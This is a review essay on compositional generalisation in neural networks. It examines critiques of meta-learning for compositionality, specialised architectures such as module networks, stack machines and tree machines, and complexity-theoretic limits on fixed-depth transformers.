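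Frank then trained language models in the ordinary way on up to 24 million words of speech to children and estimated the same quantity for them, which was close to 1. The models kept learning words but did not become better at learning them. This would be expected if children learn how to learn and conventional training doesn't teach networks to do so, or if children simply process speech faster and remember more as they grow. Frank lists both explanations without choosing between them. The comparison doesn't include a meta-trained network, which would show whether practice alone can produce the same acceleration.

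## Does practice on compositional tasks teach rules or only familiar patterns?

A transformer trained by MLC answers most queries correctly in an invented language it was not trained on. It may work out the rules of the language from the study examples and apply them. But it has also practised on 100,000 other languages, so it may only recognise familiar query patterns and fill in the current words and colours. Either ability produces high scores when the test languages resemble the practised ones. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the languages or the queries in a controlled way.

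Woydt and colleagues did this in 2025, Goodale and Mascarenhas in June 2026, and Willkomm and colleagues, a group that includes Woydt, in November 2026. All three groups tested networks that Lake and Baroni had released. Willkomm and colleagues also trained their own transformer and LSTM by the same method.

### How new were the test languages?

Lake and Baroni counted each of their 200 validation languages as new because no training language had the same rules, even in another order. By this standard, changing only the word that means "repeat three times" makes a language new. Woydt and colleagues ignored the words, compared only the forms of the rules, and found that in 179 of the 200 languages the three function rules had already occurred together in training. Willkomm and colleagues recounted and got 178. In 147 of these, the rules also came in the same order as in training, which matters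 because the earlier rule applies first when two of them fit. Another 21 languages combined familiar rule forms into a new set, and only one language contained a form absent from training.

Given this overlap, a network could do well on these languages either by inferring rules or by relying on familiar patterns, so we can't tell from the validation score which it does.

The average score also hides a lot of variation. In training, 69.3% of the queries had two to four words, and 76.5% used at most one function word. The validation queries are similar. Willkomm and colleagues' transformer got 95.2% of the validation queries right, including over 99% of those without a function word, but only 74.0% of those where the last function to apply took a whole string on each side, as "kiki" does.

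Accuracy was especially low in a few of the languages. Woydt and colleagues sampled ten answers to every validation query, and in the worst language only 41% were right. That language has one function word that doubles what comes before it, here called "twice", and another that triples it, here called "thrice". "Twice" appears in only one study example, where a colour word followed by "thrice twice" gives six circles. Other examples show that "thrice" turns one circle into three, so "twice" must double those three. The network often treated "twice" as "thrice".

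Neither sampling nor practice on wrong answers explains the result for this language. Sampling lowers the scores a little, because the network sometimes gives a less probable answer. Woydt and colleagues' network had also practised on some deliberately wrong answers, but Willkomm and colleagues later got 37–42% on this language from all five networks they tested, including one trained almost entirely on correct answers.

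### New queries in the language that people learned

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network that had scored perfectly on ten queries in the language that human participants had learned. They kept the 14 study examples, used Lake and Baroni's own program to generate 100 new queries, and ran each query with every possible assignment of colours to words. The network got 51 of the queries right under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

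One of the queries that the network got right only sometimes uses a fourth colour word, "zup", which the study examples show only by itself. Suppose that "zup" means YELLOW. In "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", "kiki" applies last and swaps the two sides. The right side, "zup fep", is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW, and the left side, "dax blicket zup", is RED YELLOW RED, so the whole answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. The network gave the right answer for 46% of the assignments, or 70% if an answer that groups the words differently also counts.

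The same network correctly answered "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". Goodale and Mascarenhas compare the network to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". This comparison is a little unfair, because the answer to the easier query is six yellow circles, which a network can get right without knowing which function applies first.

Their results for different colours are better evidence. Accuracy on the harder query was 62% when "zup" meant GREEN and 16% when it meant YELLOW, although the choice of colour has nothing to do with the rules. Lake suggested by email that they shuffle the study examples, in case the network had trouble with that particular order. Shuffling raised overall accuracy from 46% to 64%, and accuracy for YELLOW to 41%. So the order was part of the problem, but a learner that had inferred the rules wouldn't depend on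 the order or the colour.

### Rules that the network never practised

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of "fep" from "repeat three times" to "repeat n times" and adjusted the study examples to match. The network could learn the new meaning for n from 2 to 8, with accuracy falling as n grew. It couldn't learn "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once", which only requires leaving the word as it is. In training, the right-hand side of every function rule had between two and eight parts. For rules outside this range, the network even failed to copy the answers to study examples from its input.

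They also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One had no practice with rules of length four, and it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", although it had practised lengths three and five. Another practised all lengths from two to eight equally often and struggled to generalise at all.

Willkomm and colleagues included a control to test whether these failures mean that the network has trouble with anything new. A function rule has a left-hand side, which fixes the function word's position and the arguments it takes, and a right-hand side, which gives the order of the output. For example, "blicket" takes one word before it and one after it, and its right-hand side is u₁ u₂ u₁. All 126 possible right-hand sides that have seven parts and use both arguments occur in the training languages, but 19 of them never occur there with a function that takes one word before it and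 one after it. When Willkomm and colleagues tested these 19 new pairings, the transformer got 95% of the queries right and the LSTM 89%, compared with 96% and 90% on familiar pairings of the same length.

The researchers then changed how function words behave. In all the training languages, a function word follows its first argument, as in "dax fep". In one test it came first, as in "fep dax". In others it took three arguments, or ignored one of its two. The study examples demonstrated these rules just as often as in the control, but the two networks got only 13% to 45% of the queries right. When the function word came first, the usual wrong answer had one colour for every word, as if "fep" were a colour word. Even the network that had practised almost entirely on correct answers made this mistake.

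Two details affect how much this contrast shows. When a function word with two arguments moved to the front or the back, the transformer reproduced only 68–69% of the relevant study examples, compared with over 90% in the other tests, so it was already making errors before it had to generalise. The successful control is also easier than it sounds. No answer in training has more than eight circles, so a rule with seven parts almost always had single words as its arguments, whatever its left-hand side allowed. The study examples for the new pairings therefore looked like ones the network had practised, and only the hidden rule was new. The network mostly fails on a new hidden rule unless the study examples look familiar.

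The transformer shows the same dependence on form when a word means two colours. In training, each colour word stands for exactly one colour. Willkomm and colleagues gave one word a two-colour meaning, such as BLUE YELLOW for "dax", and showed it only inside longer phrases. In 328 of 1,000 languages, the transformer reproduced all 14 study examples, including the phrases with this word, but when asked for the word alone, it gave a single colour every time. It could evidently copy the phrases without working out what the word had to mean.

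They attribute these results to substitution, in which the network puts new words into structures it has already seen. They link this to the coverage principle, a proposal that transformers generalise mainly by swapping fragments that occur in the same contexts.

### Failures within the practised range

Willkomm and colleagues also looked for failures within the practised range, because a defender of MLC can say that nobody should expect a network to handle forms it never practised. Training included queries of up to eight words. As the queries grew from two words to eight, with answers of at most eight circles, the transformer's accuracy on new queries fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, though it still reproduced at least 99% of the study examples.

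On the same 293 languages, tested at every length from three words to eight, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 67.1%, so harder languages can't be the only reason for lower accuracy on longer queries. Function words aren't the only cause either. On strings of eight colour words with no function word, the transformer got 98.8% right when all the words were the same and 64.0% when they differed, even though the task only requires looking up each colour and writing the colours down in order.

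A decline in accuracy with length doesn't by itself show that a network hasn't learned rules. A learner that applies the right rules but slips now and then will make more mistakes on longer queries, as people do. But a constant rate of slips per word would lower accuracy only from 98.4% on two words to about 94% on eight, too little to explain the decline observed.

Accuracy also depends on how the words are divided between a function's two sides. Willkomm and colleagues tested a function that swaps its two sides, like "kiki", on queries of seven words. The transformer got 74–78% right when one side was a single word and 36–51% when both sides were longer, although the rule is the same in both cases.

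Their most striking test combines two functions. One, f, swaps its two sides, and the other, g, keeps them in order:

x₁ f x₂ → x₂ x₁
x₁ g x₂ → x₁ x₂.

Let a, b, c and d stand for four colour words and also for their colours. One study example has the form "a f b g c" and the answer b c a. This shows that g joins its neighbours before f swaps anything, much as multiplication comes before addition in arithmetic. If f had gone first, the answer would have been b a c.

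The test query is "a f b g c f d", which the researchers call fgf. A learner who knows the rules can solve it in three steps:

1. "b g c" gives b c.
2. "a f" followed by this gives b c a.
3. Putting "f d" after that gives d b c a.

The transformer got the right answer, d b c a, in none of the 5,000 test queries. Willkomm and colleagues also gave it the inner and outer parts as separate queries, with the same study examples. The inner part is "a f b g c", and the outer part is "b c a f d", which already contains the inner part's result. The transformer got both parts right in 98.8% of cases. In the mirror-image test, gfg with f applying first, it got both parts right every time but the whole query right 2.6% of the time.

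The transformer answered every fff query correctly, and these are as long as the fgf queries, so length wasn't the problem. In 80.5% of the fgf queries it answered d c b a, which is what fff would give, so it seems to have treated them as a familiar chain of swaps.

One released network, trained without the deliberate human-like mistakes, also got 0% on fgf but made different errors. In 54.0% of cases it answered b a d c, as if f applied before g. It had answered shorter queries with one f and one g perfectly, and those require applying g before f.

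Willkomm and colleagues chose the two worst cases to examine closely. On the other mixed queries with three functions, their transformer got between 26.1% and 98.8% right. These queries were within the practised range in length and in the kinds of rule they use, but queries with several functions were uncommon in training, so the network had little practice with their overall shape. A learner that had inferred the two rules would not need that practice.

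### What the LSTM adds

The same practice gave a worse result in an LSTM. The table shows the percentage of queries that each of Willkomm and colleagues' two networks got right.

| Test | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| All queries in the validation languages | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| Queries of two words | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Queries of eight words | 64.5 | 10.5 |
| New pairings of familiar rule parts | 95 | 89 |
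| Function word first, with one argument | 45 | 30 |
| Function word with three arguments | 34 | 35 |
| Function word that means "repeat once" | 6 | 34 |
| Both parts of fgf, asked separately | 98.8 | 6.9 |
| New queries with 40 study examples | 2 | at least 80 |

Both networks practised on the same languages, so the large gaps must come from their design or from how well the other settings suited each one. The transformer trained for 50 passes through the data and the LSTM for 25, by which time the LSTM's learning curve had levelled off. Each network was trained only once. These details are unlikely to explain such a large difference on eight-word queries, which suggests that the architecture affects how much a network can learn from the same practice. The fgf test reveals little about the LSTM, which could rarely answer the parts.

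The LSTM is clearly better in two rows, "repeat once" and 40 study examples. Its accuracy hardly changed when the number of study examples rose from the usual 14 to 40, whereas the transformer's collapsed. The transformer receives all the examples as one long string with absolute position encoding, so the extra ones occupy positions that were not used in training. This is probably the same weakness that Csordás and colleagues found on SCAN, where relative position encoding helped. If so, a change to the architecture might fix it.

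Both networks did badly when a function word came first, and about equally badly when it took three arguments. Neither had met such rules in practice, which could explain the failures, but the comparison can't rule out that both designs lacked something rule learning needs. They probably didn't lack capacity, because when Willkomm and colleagues doubled the transformer's width, its validation accuracy rose by only 2.1 points.

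### Did Lake and Baroni claim more than this?

Lake, Baroni and Irie don't seem to have published a direct reply to these critiques, although Goodale and Mascarenhas posted a first version of theirs in 2023. Possible replies have to be drawn from Lake, Baroni and Irie's other writing.

Lake and Baroni had already allowed for some of the criticism by limiting their claim to episodes that resemble the training episodes. Their claim doesn't extend to the failures on "repeat once" and "repeat nine times", on function words in new positions, on two-colour words or on answers longer than eight circles. It also doesn't extend to "repeat four times" for a network that never practised rules of that length. That limit is surprisingly tight, since most people would expect a learner that can repeat something three times or five times to manage four.

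Willkomm and colleagues think that the limit doesn't cover the contrast between their new pairings and their changed properties. This is debatable, because the changed properties are unpractised forms, which Lake and Baroni excluded. The contrast does add an explanation of where the limit lies.

The limit doesn't cover the decline between two words and eight, the 25 queries that the network always got wrong in the human test language, the effect of the colour YELLOW, or fgf. In all these cases, the network had practised on languages and query lengths of the same kind.

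### Would people do better?

Lake and Baroni aimed to match human behaviour, and the people in their experiment got only 80.7% of the queries right. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, also count human lapses in the networks' favour, but they acknowledge that small changes to the input can still change a network's behaviour unexpectedly. They think the gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever.

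Nobody has given the new queries to people, so this reply might apply to many of the failures within the practised range. People could plausibly do worse on eight words than on two, and some might answer d c b a to an fgf query. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people wouldn't fail in the same way as the network, and they argue that MLC's proponents should have checked before declaring the challenge met. That is a fair complaint about the original claim, but it doesn't settle whether people would fail in the same way.

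The reply is much weaker for the simplest failures. It is hard to believe that adults with the study examples on the screen would fail to copy the answer to "dax fep" just because the answer has only one circle. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a network that hadn't practised on human-like errors, so its mistakes can't be excused as learned imitations of human ones.

People can also take their time over a query, while the transformer had to produce each answer immediately. Woydt and colleagues regard this as a major weakness of MLC, and they want models that propose rules, check them against the study examples and correct them. In the language with "twice" and "thrice", such a check would have exposed the mistake, because tripling three circles gives nine instead of six.

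The fgf test suggests that writing down intermediate results might be enough. The transformer answered the inner query every time and the outer one 98.8% of the time, so it would nearly always get the right answer if someone wrote down the inner result as colour words and gave it back with the rest of the query. It can't carry out both steps inside a single answer. Its weights already contain most of what the task needs, but neither the training nor the way of asking gives it a place to keep the intermediate result.

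### Would wider practice cure the faults?

Irie and Lake suggest that carrying a skill over to very different problems may require training larger models on more varied tasks. Practice with "repeat once" and with function words in other positions would presumably remove those failures. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* gives more evidence that practice produces some of the human pattern of success. In it, a network trained by meta-learning could handle pairs of colours and animals that weren't among its study examples. Like people, it did better when similar examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. But the pairs came from the sort of task it had practised, so, as with MLC's own scores, it is unclear whether the network learned rules or only familiar patterns.

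It is less clear that variety alone would help with fgf. Willkomm and colleagues argue that adding fgf to the training set would only give the network one more familiar structure. The network had already practised both functions, and they think a learner with the rules should be able to derive the combination. Accuracy in Compositional-ARC, the picture version of MLC, also collapsed when the network had no study examples with two changes, which is another reason for doubt. Goodale and Mascarenhas' network did worse when it practised all rule lengths equally often, so a more even mixture isn't always better.

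One more experiment would strengthen this argument. Researchers could train a network on many queries with three or four functions, leave out fgf and gfg, and test it on those. If it got them right, practice on some combinations would have taught it something that applies to others. If it failed again, the wider practice would only have extended the range of patterns it can handle. Studies of coverage make the first outcome possible, since networks there sometimes needed only a small share of the combinations. But transformers that learned chains of string operations and had to answer directly got almost no genuinely new chains right, which suggests the network might also fail on a chain like fgf.

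Goodale and Mascarenhas also mention that GPT-4 got only 58% in Lake and Baroni's preliminary test, despite being trained on an enormous variety of text. This is weak evidence about wider practice today, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and nobody had trained it specifically on languages like the one in the test.

Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that MLC's vocabulary is fixed, so whatever practice the network gets, it can't take in a word for which it has no vector. Other forms of meta-learning keep adjusting the weights on each new task and can add words that way. Lake and Baroni suggest adding a component that copies new symbols from the study examples into the answer, which would change the architecture.

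### Does MLC meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge?

Lake and Baroni write in their abstract that they "successfully address" the challenge, but in their discussion they write that MLC doesn't solve all of it. The critics reject even this more modest claim, for different reasons.

Woydt and colleagues ask for a training method that reliably produces systematic networks. For them, MLC falls short because networks trained with it fail on fgf and on the 25 queries, and the released networks share most of these failures. A better version of MLC could still succeed.

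Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that MLC doesn't explain why minds are systematic, a problem that better results wouldn't remove. They also see a conflict between the aims of matching human behaviour and showing systematicity. The network that best predicted human answers was trained on human answers, including mistakes. But systematicity was supposed to be a property of the system that produces the behaviour, and imitating the behaviour well doesn't establish that a system has that property.

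A defender could reply that MLC does offer an explanation, which is that minds become systematic through extensive practice with systematic material. Griffiths and colleagues suggest something close to this. In their account, symbolic rules describe the problem a mind has to solve, and a neural network describes how the mind approximates the solution. Experience with language, mathematics and other rule-governed systems would then make a network's behaviour approximately systematic.

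An account based on experience may be enough if related human abilities merely tend to occur together. But if it is a law that no mind can understand "John loves the girl" without being able to understand "the girl loves John", the account also has to explain why experience never produces one ability without the other, which MLC doesn't do. Nobody has settled which of these describes people.

Either way, the account depends on a network becoming systematic through practice, and so far MLC has produced one that handles fff and both halves of fgf but not fgf itself. Willkomm and colleagues set a higher standard for showing that a network has learned rules. They would want researchers to recover an explicit grammar from its internal states and check that the grammar predicts the answers. Researchers have so far traced the internal workings of such networks only for individual tasks, such as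 applying a single function.

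## What do specialised architectures achieve under ordinary training?

MLC changed the training of a standard transformer, while other researchers have kept the training data and built networks whose design favours combining parts. Several of these networks are almost perfect on tests where a standard network gets nearly everything wrong. Their success is hard to interpret, though, because the designers often built in knowledge of the task, and some of the networks need special training methods.

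### Module networks for questions about images

A neural module network consists of small networks, called modules, that each do one part of a task. The designer connects them in a layout that fits the question, much as a programmer combines functions.

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on small images that each contain five letters or digits. The network answers yes-or-no questions such as "is there an A left of a B?" Each question combines two of 36 characters with one of four relations, which gives 5,040 possible questions. During training, each left-hand character appears with only k different right-hand characters, and the test uses all the other pairs. With k=1, the network trains on 144 questions and is tested on the other 4,896. Every training set has a million examples, so k changes only the variety of questions.

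With k=1, a network can take a shortcut like the one in the image experiments where each digit always had the same colour. If A always comes with B in training, the network can ignore the second character in the question and look for a B whenever it reads A.

Bahdanau and colleagues used three modules of the same type. In the tree layout, two modules each receive the image and one of the two characters, and the third combines their outputs according to the relation. The first two are meant to learn to locate characters and the third to compare locations, whichever characters are present. The module for the second character never receives the first, so it can't take the shortcut. In the chain layout, the image goes through the module for the first character, and each later module works on the output of the one before.

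With k=1, the tree layout was nearly perfect and the chain layout was barely better than guessing. Two general-purpose networks for visual questions, MAC and FiLM, got 13.7% and 34.7% of the new questions wrong on average. The chain did badly even with k=18, but it learned the task easily when all 35 partners appeared in training, so it had enough capacity. When Bahdanau and colleagues fed the image directly to every module in the chain, it performed about as well as the general-purpose networks. Splitting a network into modules therefore helped only when the connections suited the task.

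The researchers had chosen the tree layout by hand. To test whether training would lead to the same choice, they let the network learn a probability of using the tree instead of the chain. When this probability started at 10% and k was 1, the network kept using the chain and got 32% or 48% of new questions wrong, depending on the type of module. When it started at 90%, the errors were below 0.5%. Both layouts can fit the training data, so training presumably put little pressure on the network to switch.

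A further experiment fixed the tree layout but let each module learn which words of the question to use. With one partner per character (k=1), this network got 27.2% of questions wrong. With k=2 it got only 2.8% wrong, and nine of ten runs were almost perfect. MAC got 9.2% wrong with k=2, and its average error fell to 0.5% only with k=18. So the full tree design needed one partner per character, the partly learned one needed two, and MAC needed many more.

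*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) cautions against directly comparing ordinary networks with module networks that receive the best layout in advance. The partly learned network is a fairer comparison for MAC, although it still has the right tree layout.

### Separating word order from word meaning

*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* describes a recurrent network that processes each command in two streams. The meaning stream turns each word xⱼ into a vector mⱼ = Wxⱼ, which contains nothing about the other words. The order stream is an LSTM that reads the whole command. It represents each word only by what comes before and after it, and it determines the attention weights αᵢⱼ. The network chooses output action i from

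dᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ mⱼ.

The order stream therefore determines which words the network attends to, but not what content it retrieves from them. Suppose the network has learned from "walk twice" to attend to the first word two times. In "jump twice" the first word appears in the same context, so the order stream can produce the same attention pattern, and the meaning stream supplies JUMP both times. Russin and colleagues describe this as turning one out-of-distribution problem into two familiar ones.

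On SCAN's "add jump" split, the network averaged 78.4% over 25 runs, compared with 12.5% for a recurrent network with ordinary attention and 69.2% for a convolutional network. Most runs were nearly perfect, but a few failed badly, so the median was much higher, at 91.0%. Later papers often print this median beside other networks' averages, which makes the network look better by comparison. Accuracy fell to 42.3% when an LSTM also processed the meaning stream, so the separation does seem to cause the gain. The design did not help with longer outputs, scoring 15.2% on the length split, slightly less than the ordinary recurrent network.

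### Networks that operate a symbolic machine

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, gave part of the work to a conventional program. At each step, their network chooses one of seven instructions, such as "read the next word", "translate what you have read" or "join these pieces in this order", and the program carries it out. The program keeps unfinished pieces on a stack, a pile where items are added and removed only at the top. The network receives only the next word, the top two items of the stack and a small memory, so most of a long command can't interfere with its choice.

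The network also learns categories of words. Two words, such as "twice" and "thrice", belong to the same category if swapping them changes nothing in the sequence of instructions except which pieces to join. The categories matter on the length split, where "around" never occurs with "thrice" in training. The command "jump around right thrice" should give eight actions repeated three times, or 24. A network that applies "thrice" to "right" first gets three turns and a jump, which it repeats four times to give 16. Without the categories, the network was perfect in two of five runs and scored about 20% in the other three, which is about the best that Csordás and colleagues achieved on this split with relative position encoding. With the categories, all five runs were perfect.

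In Liu, An and colleagues (2020), *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions*, two networks rewrite the command step by step. One, the Composer, picks out a phrase that is ready for translation. The other, the Solver, translates it, stores the result and puts a variable in its place. For "jump after walk twice", the steps might be:

1. "Jump" becomes JUMP, stored as x, which leaves "x after walk twice".
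2. "Walk" becomes WALK, stored as y, which leaves "x after y twice".
3. "y twice" becomes WALK WALK, stored as y again, which leaves "x after y".
4. "x after y" means y and then x, so the answer is WALK WALK JUMP.

By the third step the verb has disappeared from the command, so the rule for "twice" can't depend on which verb it was.

The table compares these networks on SCAN, using percentages from Liu and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues. CGPS is closely related to the two-stream network.

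| Network | "Add jump" | "Around right" | Length | MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 1 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Two streams | 91 (median) | 29 | 15 | not reported |
| CGPS | 99 | 83 | 20 | 1 |
| Stack machine | 100 | 100 | 100 | not reported |
| Composer and Solver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both symbolic designs reached their perfect scores with special training, because they make discrete choices that nobody has labelled, such as which phrase to translate next. Chen and colleagues sort the examples from short to long and search for a sequence of instructions that gives the right answer to each one. Liu and colleagues also progress from short to long, but they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good answers. Without the progression, their network scored 0% on every split, even the random one. They also reward it for rules that contain only variables,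 and without this reward it scored 0% on "around right". *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions such complicated training as a drawback of symbolic approaches to SCAN.

The ordinary network's scores in the table come from earlier papers that used conventional training, so both the architecture and the training differ. In a better-controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues gave several networks the same 100 to 150 short programs, in the same order, to learn a programming language's grammar. The stack machine then parsed every test program of 5,000 symbols. A standard sequence-to-sequence network failed on all the test programs, even those of ten symbols, and so did an LSTM with a stack made of ordinary neural components. The standard network is still at a disadvantage in this comparison because it has to learn from very few examples with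 no built-in help.

### Tree operations on vectors

The Differentiable Tree Machine needs no search or reinforcement learning. In *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) based it on their co-author Smolensky's method of binding fillers to roles, where the roles are positions in a tree.

Each position has its own vector, so a matrix can move everything at one position to another. Let r_x be the vector for the position that a path x leads to, and r_0x the vector for the position reached by going left first and then following x. The matrix

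D = Σ_x r_x r_0xᵀ

takes whatever is at 0x and puts it at x. Applied to a whole tree, it extracts the left branch and moves it up one level, whatever words the branch contains. A similar matrix extracts the right branch, and two more join a pair of trees under a new root. The designers fix these matrices, and training never changes them.

A transformer layer decides which operations to use. At each step it gives them weights that add up to one and chooses the trees they apply to, and the machine stores the weighted mixture:

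O = w_L left(T_L) + w_R right(T_R) + w_J (join(T₁, T₂) + s ⊗ r_root).

Here s is the symbol for the new root. Small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output, so the usual gradient training works on the whole machine. During training, the mixtures tended towards a single operation at each step, although the objective did not require it.

Soulos and colleagues trained the machine on 10,000 examples to convert sentence trees into logical formulas and back. It got 100% on sentences with adjectives it had not seen in training and 100% on sentences with new structures. A transformer got 100% on ordinary test items and 0% on both kinds of new sentence. Versions of the transformer and LSTM designed for trees got at most 10% on the new sentences, so having the input in the form of a tree wasn't enough. In another task, the network had to extract branches from a tree, which two of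 the machine's built-in operations already do. The machine got 93% of the items with new structures right and the transformer 68%, but this is weaker evidence of generalisation because the designers had already supplied the solution.

The original machine had 72 million weights and could handle only trees. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (Soulos, Conklin and colleagues, 2024) replaced its matrices with numbered positions. The root is 1, its left child is 2 and its right child is 3, and every position in the left branch is even. To extract that branch, the machine keeps the even positions and halves their numbers. The new version has about one million weights. It also accepts ordinary sentences by treating each word as a one-node tree.

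### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

The main objection to specialised designs, which Csordás and colleagues raised, is that methods inspired by SCAN have helped little elsewhere. Some don't even work on other parts of SCAN. CGPS gets 99% on "add jump" but about 1% on the maximum compound divergence splits, no better than a standard transformer. It can handle a new word in a familiar structure, but the other splits pose different problems.

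Defenders of specialised architectures can reply that newer designs are more general. Chen and colleagues' stack machine also learned a small English-to-French translation task and an invented language with 14 study examples that earlier work had given to people. The researchers argue that the usual natural-language benchmarks are a poor test of such designs, because their main difficulty is ambiguous and noisy input rather than new combinations.

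The table provides a broader check using the newer tree machine. It lists the best percentage score from five runs for networks that Soulos and colleagues trained from scratch. GeoQuery is a set of questions about US geography that the network must turn into database queries.

| Test | Standard transformer | Tree machine |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, word seen in one training example | 8 | 99 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 7 | 75 |
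| SCAN, new templates | 100 | 95 |
| SCAN, MCD splits | 2 | 3 |
| Program translation, new variable name | 3 | 61 |
| GeoQuery, ordinary items | 88 | 73 |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 26 | 20 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 79 | 20 |
| GeoQuery, compound divergence | 40 | 36 |

The tree machine is much better with new words, including a variable called z after training on programs that use only x and y. Its 75% on longer SCAN outputs depends on a hand-written parser that turns SCAN's answers into trees. With a generic way of making trees, it scored 6%, about the same as the transformer.

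On GeoQuery, the only natural-language data in the comparison, the tree machine did worse than the transformer on every split. Soulos and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from small differences, because the dataset has only about 500 training examples and every model struggled. That caution is reasonable for 20% against 26%, but on new templates the tree machine trailed by nearly 60 percentage points.

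They also tested NQG, which uses a neural network to learn an explicit grammar. It scored perfectly on SCAN's length and MCD splits but 0% on new templates, and it took more than a week to train and evaluate on the program translation task. The newer designs therefore handle more kinds of change than the early ones, but there is only weak evidence that they handle messier data. Russin and colleagues add that specialised designs have been hard to scale up to language modelling, where large standard transformers dominate.

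### Does built-in modularity reduce the data needed?

In Bahdanau and colleagues' experiment, a suitable layout cut the number of partners each character needed. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation for this kind of reduction. Roughly, suppose a network has to see ten values of each input to learn a function. If the function has m inputs and no further structure, the network needs about 10^m examples. If the function is a sum of parts that each depend on only b numbers, about 10^b examples per part might be enough, however large m is.

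Their modular network has this form:

ŷ(x) = (1/√K) Σⱼ ŷⱼ(Ûⱼᵀx).

The modular network sums the outputs of K modules. Each module ŷⱼ receives only Ûⱼᵀx, a short list of b numbers computed from the whole input. The error can be calculated if networks are treated as linear functions of their weights. In this simplified model, the number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with m, while the number a modular network needs doesn't depend on m, provided that the task is also a sum of functions that each depend on only a few numbers computed from the input.

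The exponential growth is partly an assumption, because Boopathy and colleagues choose target functions whose complexity grows exponentially with m, in line with earlier research. They also trained ordinary networks to predict sums of sine waves, and the errors followed the predicted trends, although the networks did worse than predicted when they had little data. These results don't conflict with those of Redhardt and colleagues, whose plain networks learned sums of modules from a small share of the possible tasks, because the inputs in that study always had 16 numbers.

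According to Boopathy and colleagues, a modular design is often not enough in practice, because training doesn't match the modules to the parts of the task. They added a learning rule that does, and report better generalisation on sine waves and on an image task. Bahdanau and colleagues' network had much the same difficulty when it had to learn how to arrange its own modules.

### What does a success prove?

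A specialised architecture's success on the same data shows that its inductive bias helps, but a standard network may still be able to learn the same thing. In Bahdanau and colleagues' hardest test, three of 15 MAC runs had error rates of only about 0.5%. In these runs, one part of the network attended mainly to the first character in the question and another mainly to the second, so MAC had learned a division of labour like the one that the tree layout imposes.

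The results on "add jump" are similar. The two-stream design greatly improves performance, but standard transformers also solve this split when the training data contain many verbs or when they practise with MLC. No SCAN split requires a special design, since *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a pretrained language model can solve SCAN with a prompt containing only 14 examples.

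In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the failures are architectural and that more data or better training won't fix them. They build on the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's version of the argument about guarantees. Ancient astronomers could explain why Mercury and Venus always stay near the Sun in the sky only by adding a special assumption to their Earth-centred model, whereas in a Sun-centred model this follows from the planets' orbits. Eponon and colleagues regard chain of thought and similar techniques as special assumptions of this kind. They propose an architecture called ReSynth, which would separate reasoning, identity and memory so that systematic behaviour follows from the design.

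Their argument is about whether an architecture guarantees systematic behaviour, and a standard transformer clearly doesn't. But they also cite low scores on SCAN as evidence, and those scores depend heavily on the training data. The specialised designs show that separate components don't guarantee systematic behaviour either. Bahdanau and colleagues' modules failed when they were arranged in a chain. Chen and colleagues' stack machine can read a whole command and write out a memorised answer in a single instruction, and their training procedure has to steer it away from doing so. ReSynth is only a conceptual proposal, so nobody has tested whether it would avoid the same problem.

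## Are there limits that training cannot remove?

With suitable training, a standard transformer learns to handle "jump twice", so SCAN gives no evidence that the architecture rules out a solution. For a few other tasks, complexity theory makes it very likely that no transformer of fixed size can succeed at every input length. For many more, suitable weights exist, but training on short examples leads to weights that fail on longer inputs.

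### What a fixed number of layers can compute

In each layer of a transformer, all positions exchange information at once, and the number of layers stays the same however long the input is. As Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) explain in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, this means that a transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits whose gates output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold. The circuits may have more gates for longer inputs, but not more layers.

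Parity, the question of whether a string has an even number of 1s, is in TC⁰. The order of the symbols doesn't matter, so a circuit can count all the 1s together and check the total. Keeping track of five objects while someone rearranges them is harder because order matters. If cups A, B and C stand in a row, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B C A, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B.

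A circuit can still save time by merging neighbouring moves. In three rounds, eight moves become four, then two, then one. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so if each layer could do one round, twelve layers could handle at most 4,096 moves. For three or four objects, cleverer methods need only a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is. Nobody knows such a method for five objects, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

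Training probably cannot remove every limit. One example is the task of reading a list of moves that rearrange five objects and giving their final order. Most complexity theorists believe that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If they are right, and the numbers inside the network don't have too many digits, no training can make a fixed-depth transformer solve this task in one pass for lists of every length. This limit comes from the architecture, since a recurrent network can read the moves one at a time and only has to remember which of the 120 possible arrangements is the current one. However, the limit only applies when the lists can be arbitrarily long. For any fixed maximum length, a large enough transformer has weights that solve the task. The SCAN benchmark has a finite set of commands, so no argument of this kind applies to it.

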